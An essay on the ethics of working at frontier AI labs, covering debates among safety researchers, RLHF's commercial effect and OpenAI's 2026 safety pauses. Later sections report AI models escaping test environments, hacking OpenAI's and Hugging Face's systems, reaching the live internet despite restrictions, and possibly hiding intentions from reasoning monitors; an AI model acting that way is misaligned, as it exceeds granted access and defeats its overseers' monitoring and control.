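In the essay announcing his move to Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that he supports efforts to make sure none ever is.

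He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could think of, and it came down to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. People would have little experience with these AIs and would find their work increasingly hard to check. Some of the AIs might be working against the people relying on them. Writing the plan in detail made him more pessimistic.

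Carlsmith doesn't think better medicine or a richer economy currently justifies the danger of building superintelligence. In his view, a company's only respectable reason to try is that someone else may build it instead. The obvious remedy is to stop everybody, which he calls capability restraint. He distinguishes this from safety progress, which is learning how to make AI systems safe.

He wants both because most plans for restraint are meant to allow time for progress on safety, and someone has to do that work. A permanent halt might not depend on safety research, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on achieving one. He also doubts that outsiders are always better placed to promote restraint. For example, a company can publish credible evidence that its own models are dangerous, or support regulation that its rivals oppose.

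Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, though he adds that a fair comparison has to include whatever its staff would do instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing even if that would cripple its business.

He says his decision doesn't depend on that judgement, because a job can do good even at an institution that does harm. A new employee mostly strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should start by assuming they will do harm. But a particular job may be an exception. For example, a safety researcher who finds a dangerous flaw might reduce the risk more than she increases it by helping the company succeed.

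Even then, taking the job could be wrong for reasons unrelated to its results, like those that troubled George in Williams's example. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't try to settle it. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, and names two at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez.

His own job is harder to defend in this way than a job looking for flaws. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. If an AI ever tries to take over the world, it will most likely be disobeying such a document, so improving the text may not help much. The difficulty is getting an AI to obey even a rule as easy to write as "do not take over the world".

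Carlsmith accepts much of this objection. He answers that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, just as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear, and the document could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the work is useful, but weaker grounds for thinking it is useful enough to outweigh contributing to a project with a double-digit chance of ending in disaster.

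He took some precautions in case he was wrong. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares lose their value. If he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, but accepted that he was making this problem worse.

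### Has he argued himself out of the job?

The reader who said the essay justifies not working at Anthropic thought Carlsmith's replies were much weaker than the objections he himself had raised. This reader thought Carlsmith was straining to justify a job he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. Another reader answered that Carlsmith might just weigh the arguments differently.

The essay is consistent, because Carlsmith's position has the same structure as "don't build it, but if you do, build it safely". He can also consistently deny that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because its closure wouldn't stop the race if some of its competitors intend to carry on regardless.

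The critic had a better point about alternatives. Carlsmith could have worked against the race, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty or explaining the danger to the public, and the critic thought he would be very good at it. Showing that his job does some good isn't enough, because that work might do more. Carlsmith acknowledges that much of his uncertainty comes from this question, but says he won't explain his thinking about it in the essay. He argues that working at Anthropic is permissible and perhaps useful, but leaves out most of the comparison needed to show that it was his best option.

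Another weakness is that he depends on Anthropic to act well later. He thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked what conditions would call for this, and whether investors would then replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. The reader added that investors alone couldn't remove him, because a trust controlled three of the company's five board seats as of November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

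### Is the race really unstoppable?

Carlsmith's case depends on the forecast that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. In March 2026, after joining the company, he examined that forecast in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and found it less certain than many people assume.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. In his example, you think the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

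To see what follows, suppose you value a future led by your own country at 1, one led by your rival at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. These values are invented, as is the assumption that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected value to you is then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your best choice is to do what your rival does. If they go slowly, winning by rushing isn't worth an extra 40 percent chance of extinction. When both sides see it this way, either a race or a joint slowdown can last, depending on what each side expects the other to do. But with these figures, if you value a future led by your rival at less than a ninth of one led by you, rushing is better for you whatever they do, and the slowdown breaks down.

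It also breaks down if one side doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith gives this as a reason the real situation may be worse than either game, and his reason for thinking Anthropic shouldn't simply stop is similar. But he warns that predictions about rivals can be self-fulfilling, because if everyone says the others will never slow down, everyone has a reason to race.

Insiders who say "it's happening anyway" may be right about what will happen if they leave quietly, but if enough of them say it in public, they help make it true. Carlsmith avoids some of this problem by saying that a halt is possible and worth working for. He supports "building the brakes", so that governments can stop development if the evidence shows they must. He also thinks it should be illegal for a company to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that its system meets clear safety standards.

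He wants a halt, but he might oppose a bad version of one. An international ban could concentrate power over AI in very few hands or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of a ban even when a considerable risk from AI remains.

### Coxon leaves, Hubinger and Marks stay

Jacob Coxon, Carlsmith, Hubinger and Samuel Marks all signed the July letter while working at Anthropic, according to a copy of the list of signatories published as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). When Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of his warning but stayed, even though Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

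Coxon, Hubinger and Marks could share every belief about the danger and still have good reasons to choose differently, because their jobs differed. Coxon worked on training models, not on safety, and his work was part of what he thought companies should stop doing. By leaving, he stopped contributing to it, even if Anthropic soon replaced him. Hubinger and Marks lead teams that look for ways models go wrong. If they left, the company could go on training models with fewer experienced people checking them.

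The computer scientist and author Cal Newport objected that people who believe such things should stop. This is a strong argument against someone in Coxon's old job. An engineer who thinks her work has a one in ten chance of helping to kill everyone needs an extraordinary justification for continuing, and a good salary or an interesting problem isn't one. The objection is less convincing against Hubinger. A 10 percent risk is a reason for him to do whatever lowers it most, but it doesn't show whether that means staying or leaving.

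Newport's objection does raise a problem that safety researchers can't avoid. When people predict a catastrophe and keep working for a company that might cause it, outsiders may conclude that they don't mean it. Soares says policy experts already dismiss the companies' warnings in this way. But a warning from inside also has some credibility because it goes against the employer's interests.

Many people who train models, as Coxon did, signed the July letter and stayed in their jobs. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, wrote that models do more of this work every month and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

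One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities gave an unusually direct defence of that work in 2025. The employee thought that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course, though slowing down by a factor of five to ten would probably be better still. The employee still thought that working on capabilities was probably good overall, because Anthropic in particular should have more influence, but counted speeding up AI development as a downside. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way, but they didn't seem to.

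Staff at every company can use this defence, which weakens it. If people at three companies each believe that theirs is the safest and work hard to put it ahead, all three go faster, and at most one group is right. The employee's condition for quitting is more promising, but people at different companies can't know that they agree unless they say so. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote when he signed the July letter that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies all know that the others want to slow down.

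### Should insiders say that they want a ban?

In 2025, Ishual and Bagiński argued that insiders who prefer a ban to the race have a duty to say so publicly. They didn't ask anyone to resign. An employee could tell the world that the best plan is for everyone to stop, and that her work at the company is the second best in case nobody does. They compared this to the Cold War, when the United States kept its nuclear weapons but made clear that it would reduce them if the Soviet Union did the same.

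They separately asked influential insiders to press their companies to let staff speak without punishment, and to say publicly if the companies refuse. They also wanted outsiders who worry about AI to admire people who join a company and speak out, and to be very suspicious of those who join and keep quiet. They argued that if a researcher keeps quiet, it is impossible to tell whether they are worried or just want an exciting, well-paid job and have learned to sound worried.

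They also feared that the job changes people through small compromises, each of which can look reasonable at the time, until someone who came to change the company is just doing its work. Taking a public position early makes this drift easier to notice. Ishual described friends at AI companies who were afraid of losing their colleagues' respect, or even their jobs. He found this fear illogical, because calling for a rule that stops every company demands less of an employer than asking it to accept a safety burden alone.

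Ishual argued in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* that each person who stays silent slightly strengthens the public's belief that there is no serious danger. People who find a statement imperfect can sign it and publish their reservations, as long as they don't think anything in it is false.

Some readers objected to the pressure. One saw the proposal as a threat because it asked others to think less of people who didn't comply. Another expected that such a norm would eventually push researchers to say more than they believed. That would also defeat the norm's purpose, because politicians would learn very little from researchers' calls for a ban if researchers had to make them to keep their friends.

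Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the main reply from inside an AI company. He doesn't think a ban is politically achievable, and he expects governments would implement one badly. He also doesn't believe alignment is so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He asked his critics to remember that someone who doesn't call for a ban may simply disagree with them.

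Nanda also thought that speaking out would be a poor tactic even for someone who agreed. A statement would achieve nothing if nobody noticed it, and if people did, senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening when it mattered. He would have been shocked if more than about 50 employees, out of thousands, had called for everyone to shut down, and he doubted that a few more names would matter when people as famous as Hinton had already spoken out. He preferred an internal memo as a way to change a company's culture.

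Soares thought Nanda underestimated how much a clear statement from inside a company could do. Companies often say that AI is risky. He argued that their researchers would be sending a very different message if they said that governments should shut down everyone, including their employer, and that they do this work only because others are allowed to. Elected officials had told him they noticed nobody was saying this. He thought even twelve respected people at one company could make the idea easier for colleagues to discuss, and eventually for the company's leaders to say.

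Another reason he asked alignment researchers in particular was that companies point to their work to justify continuing, so their apparent approval helps keep the race going. He expected policymakers to take notice if all of them resigned in protest. Nanda doubted it, because much of the ordinary work of getting a model to do what users want can look like alignment research to policymakers, and most of the people who do that work aren't especially worried and wouldn't leave.

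If a company could easily present other work as alignment, as Nanda replies, then it doesn't need worried researchers for its reputation, and their presence does less harm than Soares fears. But the reply also weakens the position of Nanda's own side, because it means that outsiders can't tell from the existence of an alignment team whether anyone is working on the dangers that people like Hubinger describe.

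### Interviews and company permission

The two men disagreed most sharply about interviews. Nanda explained that large companies generally let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them to avoid remarks that would make a damaging headline. Someone who broke that trust would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might be fired for defying the company after that. Nanda tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile, but he admitted that listeners might draw some wrong conclusions about his views. He considered this a real downside but thought that his other work justified it.

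Soares wanted researchers who think the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better to say so in a brief, friendly aside at the beginning or end of an interview. If a company forbade even that, he would regard its alignment work as partly a way of making the race look respectable, and he thought the researcher should consider leaving and telling the public why. Using alignment work this way is a form of safetywashing, presenting work as safety progress when it mainly serves a product or a reputation.

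Nanda answered that a rule made by a communications department shows little about the rest of a large company. The staff who approve interviews are there to avoid bad publicity, and they aren't the people he tries to influence about how to train models. Soares accepted that companies are inconsistent in this way but saw it as an opportunity, because a researcher could challenge a warning and force senior managers to decide what the company's policy really was.

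Soares has the better argument about interviews with people who want a ban. Nanda doesn't want one, so he can stay silent about it without misleading anyone about his own preference. But a researcher who wants a ban and spends an hour cheerfully explaining alignment techniques without mentioning that misleads listeners about something they need to know.

How much researchers risk by speaking out is less clear. Soares noted that Hubinger evidently could say such things and keep his job at Anthropic. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated in reply to Ishual and Bagiński that racing towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed very bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. He still worked at OpenAI the following July, when he wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

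These examples may be unrepresentative, because people who expect to suffer for speaking out are less likely to do so. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to talk publicly, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed at OpenAI. Looking back, he often couldn't name anything specific that had been worth fearing. Such fear can keep people silent even if the company would never have punished them.

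Nanda's forecast about numbers has been right so far. Far fewer than 50 employees of the three companies signed the October statement, although its organisers weren't campaigning among staff. Nanda signed the July letter, said it was obviously good to have the option of a slowdown, and was glad to see agreement across companies.

Soares had predicted that frank employees would make it easier for company leaders to speak, and by September 2026 several of those leaders supported a slowdown. That doesn't show that the employees caused the change. An AI model had attacked another company over the summer, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the new momentum to that summer's leaps in capabilities. One participant in the 2025 argument had similarly said that ChatGPT changed opinion in Washington by showing people what AI could do.

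The July letter also gives a rough idea of how comfortable employees feel. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatures (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request and it didn't ask anyone to stop. Some of these signatories may only have wanted to avoid strangers' attention online. An employee who wants a prohibition has less protection, because no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the October statement when the organisers published their count.

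## Does safety work inside AI companies slow, change or speed what they build?

Worried researchers who stay at AI companies are betting that their work makes the technology less dangerous than it would be without them. The evidence so far is mixed. One alignment method helped turn language models into very popular products, and estimates of how much this will speed up the arrival of powerful AI range from a few days to a couple of months. In 2026, safety tests and accidents led OpenAI to pause parts of its training for days or weeks at a time. There is no public case of safety staff persuading a leading company to give up building more powerful models.

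### The case against joining

Joe Rogero wrote in 2025 that he always says no when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier AI company, even if they want to do safety research. He expects most safety work there to either help the companies build more capable models or give them an excuse for doing so. Human feedback training, for instance, made chatbots marketable. Engineers can treat a test for a dangerous ability as a target, and research on what happens inside a model may show them how to make it more efficient.

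Rogero also doubts that insiders have much influence. Companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a newcomer is unlikely to see it. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because the company can then keep her away from sensitive research. There may never be an obvious moment to speak out, so she might wait too long. He thinks that if Anthropic's alignment researchers advised against training the next model, the company couldn't follow that advice for long.

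Ellen (2024) had already argued, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that safety researchers can't catch up while other engineers keep making the systems more complex and connecting them to more of the world. In Ellen's view, techniques for inspecting and aligning a model help turn it into a product, and a researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Companies also change their plans under competitive pressure, and an employee whose manager assigns her different work can do it or get fired. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

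The claim about recruitment has some support. Ellen had complained to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, about the AI company jobs it advertised. These included software engineering, product and IT support roles, on a job board that described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The organisation removed one job Ellen had flagged, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had. The job board was therefore also sending some people who worry about AI towards ordinary commercial work, though it isn't known how many took such jobs.

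### What defenders of inside work say

80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed. It thought even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some of its readers.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) says that some jobs at these companies might be extremely harmful and that people who take one should be willing to leave. It recommends avoiding most roles outside safety unless you feel very good about the company's leadership. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it also speeds up AI. Insiders can work with stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can, and they have access to the people who would have to adopt a new safety process.

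80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, so an engineer who accepts probably speeds up the work a little more than her replacement would have. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of good people.

One of Ellen's readers still argued from replaceability. If a safety-minded person turns the job down, the reader wrote, the company will hire someone less skilled and less worried. It will still use its safety team for publicity, but its staff will hear fewer warnings from colleagues. The reader thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist who talks about extinction but may listen to an engineer who does.

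A reader of Rogero's essay asked how anyone would align AI if the leading companies employed no alignment researchers. Rogero answered that engineers could apply a method that outsiders had published. That might be true once a method exists, but outsiders would struggle to develop one without access to the most capable models, which belong to the companies.

Another reader thought the case against joining fails if a company has even a 20 percent chance of aligning superintelligence, because one person who raised that chance to 20.01 percent would have done something incredible. But that person might also speed the company up and leave everybody else less time.

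An example with invented numbers shows how small an effect can decide whether the new employee's work helps or harms. Suppose independent researchers have a 50 percent chance of finishing their work before a company builds superintelligence. Superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of going well if they finish in time and a 20 percent chance if they don't. The new employee raises the 20 percent figure by 0.01 percentage points, which improves the overall chance by 0.005 points. Her work does net harm if it lowers the independent researchers' chance of finishing in time by more than about 0.008 points. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so it is better to look at what a whole type of safety work has done.

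### How human feedback training works

The best-known test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's opinions of a model's answers into training. Its developers worked on it partly as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. It usually goes like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At this stage it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.
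2. People write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
4. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
5. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty if it drifts too far from the version in step 2.

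In step 4, the scores usually have to fit this formula:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A leads by 2 points, it is 88 percent.

The method is useful for safety because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot write a rule for. Its main weakness is that the model learns to give answers that people rate highly, which may not be the answers they would want if they understood everything the model had done.

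The same training also makes a model easier to sell. A chatbot that follows instructions and avoids insulting people is safer and more pleasant to use, so companies were never likely to get the safety benefit without the commercial one.

### Did it speed up AI by days or by months?

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after the company released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) stood by the decision to work on it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with this approach. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing those problems.

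He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. (Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days.) He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not in the top 10.

Christiano thought developing RLHF had done little harm, because simpler methods, such as training a chatbot to imitate good conversations, would have worked nearly as well. He also thought other engineers would have developed RLHF before long anyway. He was more worried that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models at all.

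A critic who had argued with him about this for years thought the harm was much greater. ChatGPT had become the most successful AI product ever, and the critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. UBS, a bank, estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. The critic guessed that it had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

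The two came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of the critic's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by one or two months.

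They still disagreed about whether simpler training would have been enough. OpenAI had released two similar models shortly before, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. One reader found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the model trained by imitation, while another thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use. OpenAI may have trained the two earlier models on different data, so comparing them can't show whether simpler training would have been enough.

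Microsoft then released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that often behaved badly. The critic took this as evidence that a company couldn't sell a chatbot without RLHF, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Rogero and Ellen are right that RLHF, a safety method, helped to sell the product. It is less clear how much harm that did. Christiano's best defence is that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. If so, he did little to speed up AI, but also little to make it safer. When a reader pointed this out, Christiano replied that it matters a lot whether something happens sooner or in a different way. That applies to speeding up AI as well as to making it safer, so his case depends on whether researchers made good use of the extra time they had to study RLHF's flaws.

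ChatGPT also alerted the public and politicians to what AI could do. Christiano thought alerting them sooner might even have been good, since few people were working to reduce the risks in 2018. The critic feared that rules would be harder to pass once two of the world's largest companies were racing. Another reader replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors more than it hurts them.

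### Can a safety test measure something else?

A similar overlap affects the tests that companies use to show progress on safety. For a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and his co-authors combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the results of each safety test followed that score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

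Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge had a correlation of about 0.8 with models' general capability. A company could therefore improve its results on these tests just by training a more capable model, and present the improvement as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on other tests, including one that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

A high correlation means that the company would probably have achieved much of the improvement without a safety team. The test can still be useful, since a model with more factual knowledge can avoid more falsehoods. The study doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable, because it compared finished models and can't separate the effect of the research from that of everything else their makers did.

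The dispute over RLHF and the *Safetywashing* study both concern models several generations old. A newer figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The company had expanded the automated systems that monitor its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. It estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could do about a sixth less of the monitored work.

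This type of safety work is a direct cost to the developer, and it doesn't make each model more attractive the way training on human feedback (RLHF) did. OpenAI said its stronger security had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such work could still speed up AI indirectly by giving managers the confidence to continue.

### What stopped in 2026, and why

Five public cases from June to October 2026 show OpenAI delaying, limiting or stopping something because of concerns about safety or security.

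| When | What OpenAI delayed, limited or stopped | What prompted it | Who asked or decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | General release of GPT-5.6 | Security concerns | US government asked |
| July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure during use inside the company | OpenAI |
| July and August | Some work with tools, two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that the Astra model was unusually good at hacking | OpenAI |
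| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of the company's safety standard | OpenAI |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model got past its internet restrictions | OpenAI |

The June delay is weak evidence of safety staff's influence because the government asked for it, though company tests may have contributed to the government's concern. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to approve access customer by customer.

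In July, OpenAI paused its limited internal use of a model that could work on hard problems for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and that it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

Safety testing then helped cause a much more serious incident. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got out of the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring at the time didn't cover every run in which models used tools. The biologist Philippe Kourilsky had raised the underlying problem in 1975, when he asked how anyone could measure a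 danger without taking some risk.

OpenAI immediately paused some work in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as "Critical". For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned run was still on hold.

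The assessment of Astra is the best evidence in these cases that safety work changed a company's behaviour. An accident can alarm managers even at a company with no safety staff, but this rating depended on people who designed the hacking tests and decided in advance which results would count as critical. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI continued preparing the model for release.

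Later that month OpenAI did withhold one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was supposed to train on a stored copy of the web reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and looked for others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

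OpenAI said that its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption had failed, so the people who wrote the safety case had given the company a clear reason to stop. Without it, managers could more easily have treated the incident as a minor fault in one run.

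OpenAI had also made it easier for staff to stop a run. Under rules it announced in August, monitoring systems page the safety, security and research teams about the most serious warnings. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm, they have to pause the training or test (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). They therefore don't have to prove that something is dangerous before stopping a run, whereas the psychologists who advised interrogators at Guantánamo had no such rule to cite.

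These rules work only if the monitoring works. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which Fortune notes isn't always an accurate guide to a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI resumed after eleven days, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

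Rogero said that no major company would notice its safety efforts failing and stop until it understood more. OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of that claim, but one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and the September one ended once the company had dealt with a security problem. OpenAI stopped to improve containment and then continue, like the biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974. The hold on its largest run came closer to what Rogero wanted, because OpenAI said it needed more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

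The 25 days of these two pauses can't simply offset the weeks that may have been lost to RLHF, because the pauses affected only part of one company's work, while ChatGPT changed investment across the industry.

Outsiders also can't tell how much the company's safety staff influenced each decision. OpenAI's August statement attributes every decision to "we." A safety researcher may have insisted on the pause, or executives may have ordered it because they feared another hack and the lawsuits that might follow.

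### A team that ended and a promise that went

OpenAI had made a much larger commitment three years earlier, in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

The OpenAI team lasted less than a year. Several senior members left in spring 2024 and complained of a lack of support, and 80,000 Hours says the company had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, which would have made it harder for the public to learn of such a dispute.

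This is good evidence for Ellen's claim that companies change course under pressure. The promise was public and specific, and prominent researchers led the team, but that didn't protect it. OpenAI continued alignment research after the team ended. In August 2026 the company said it was applying alignment techniques at more stages of training, and it moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether this later research addresses the problem the superalignment team was supposed to solve or mainly the hacking risks of current models.

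In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place in time. It removed that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

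Carlsmith gives much the same reason for thinking that Anthropic shouldn't shut down. The argument is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. But the original promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would be expensive, and a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of that promise has lost one of her reasons for being there. The change also supports Rogero's prediction that the company couldn't afford to stop for long.

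Although Anthropic abandoned its promise, 80,000 Hours thinks that the company's 2023 policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both adopted similar frameworks within about a year. OpenAI later rated Astra as critical under its version. If 80,000 Hours is right, staff who wrote safety rules at Anthropic helped to change what a competitor did three years later, after Anthropic had weakened its own rules.

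### Did the incidents strengthen calls for limits?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had incidents to disclose. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported. Meta said one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly.

Calls for limits grew at the same time. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out the week after the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and it links the disclosures to wider concern about how companies develop their models.

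OpenAI used the incidents to argue for rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it says that its investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. Eight days after the September incident, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that nobody could yet make these documents as rigorous as the ones for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

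By December OpenAI had gone further and proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold before continuing. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI didn't say where the threshold should be or how a company would pass the check. It argued that its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do.

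This is roughly what Anthropic said when it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies are reluctant to stop alone but say they would accept a rule that applied to everyone. Safety findings may help bring about such a rule by making a disaster seem more likely to the companies as well as to voters.

The findings have been less helpful to people who want a prohibition. Most of these proposals would let development continue under conditions, and the same incidents can support wider use of AI. If a model breaks into a company's systems, that is a reason to hold back the next model, but also a reason to buy it for defense. OpenAI argues in its policy paper that governments should get advanced AI to people who defend computer networks, because attackers will soon have it too. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models.

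Safety staff don't deserve all the credit for this political effect. The Hugging Face incident harmed another company, which could have disclosed the hack if OpenAI had kept quiet. The public might have learned of it even if OpenAI had employed no safety researchers, though perhaps with much less detail about what had gone wrong. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of what insiders can contribute, because the company reported finding the breaches after OpenAI's announcement had given everyone a reason to look.

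### What is missing is a comparison

It is hard to tell whether safety staff make an AI company less dangerous, because nobody can observe the same company without them, and comparing different companies is a poor substitute. When 80,000 Hours updated its advice in 2024, it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent Google DeepMind had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, while Meta had not. But in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems.

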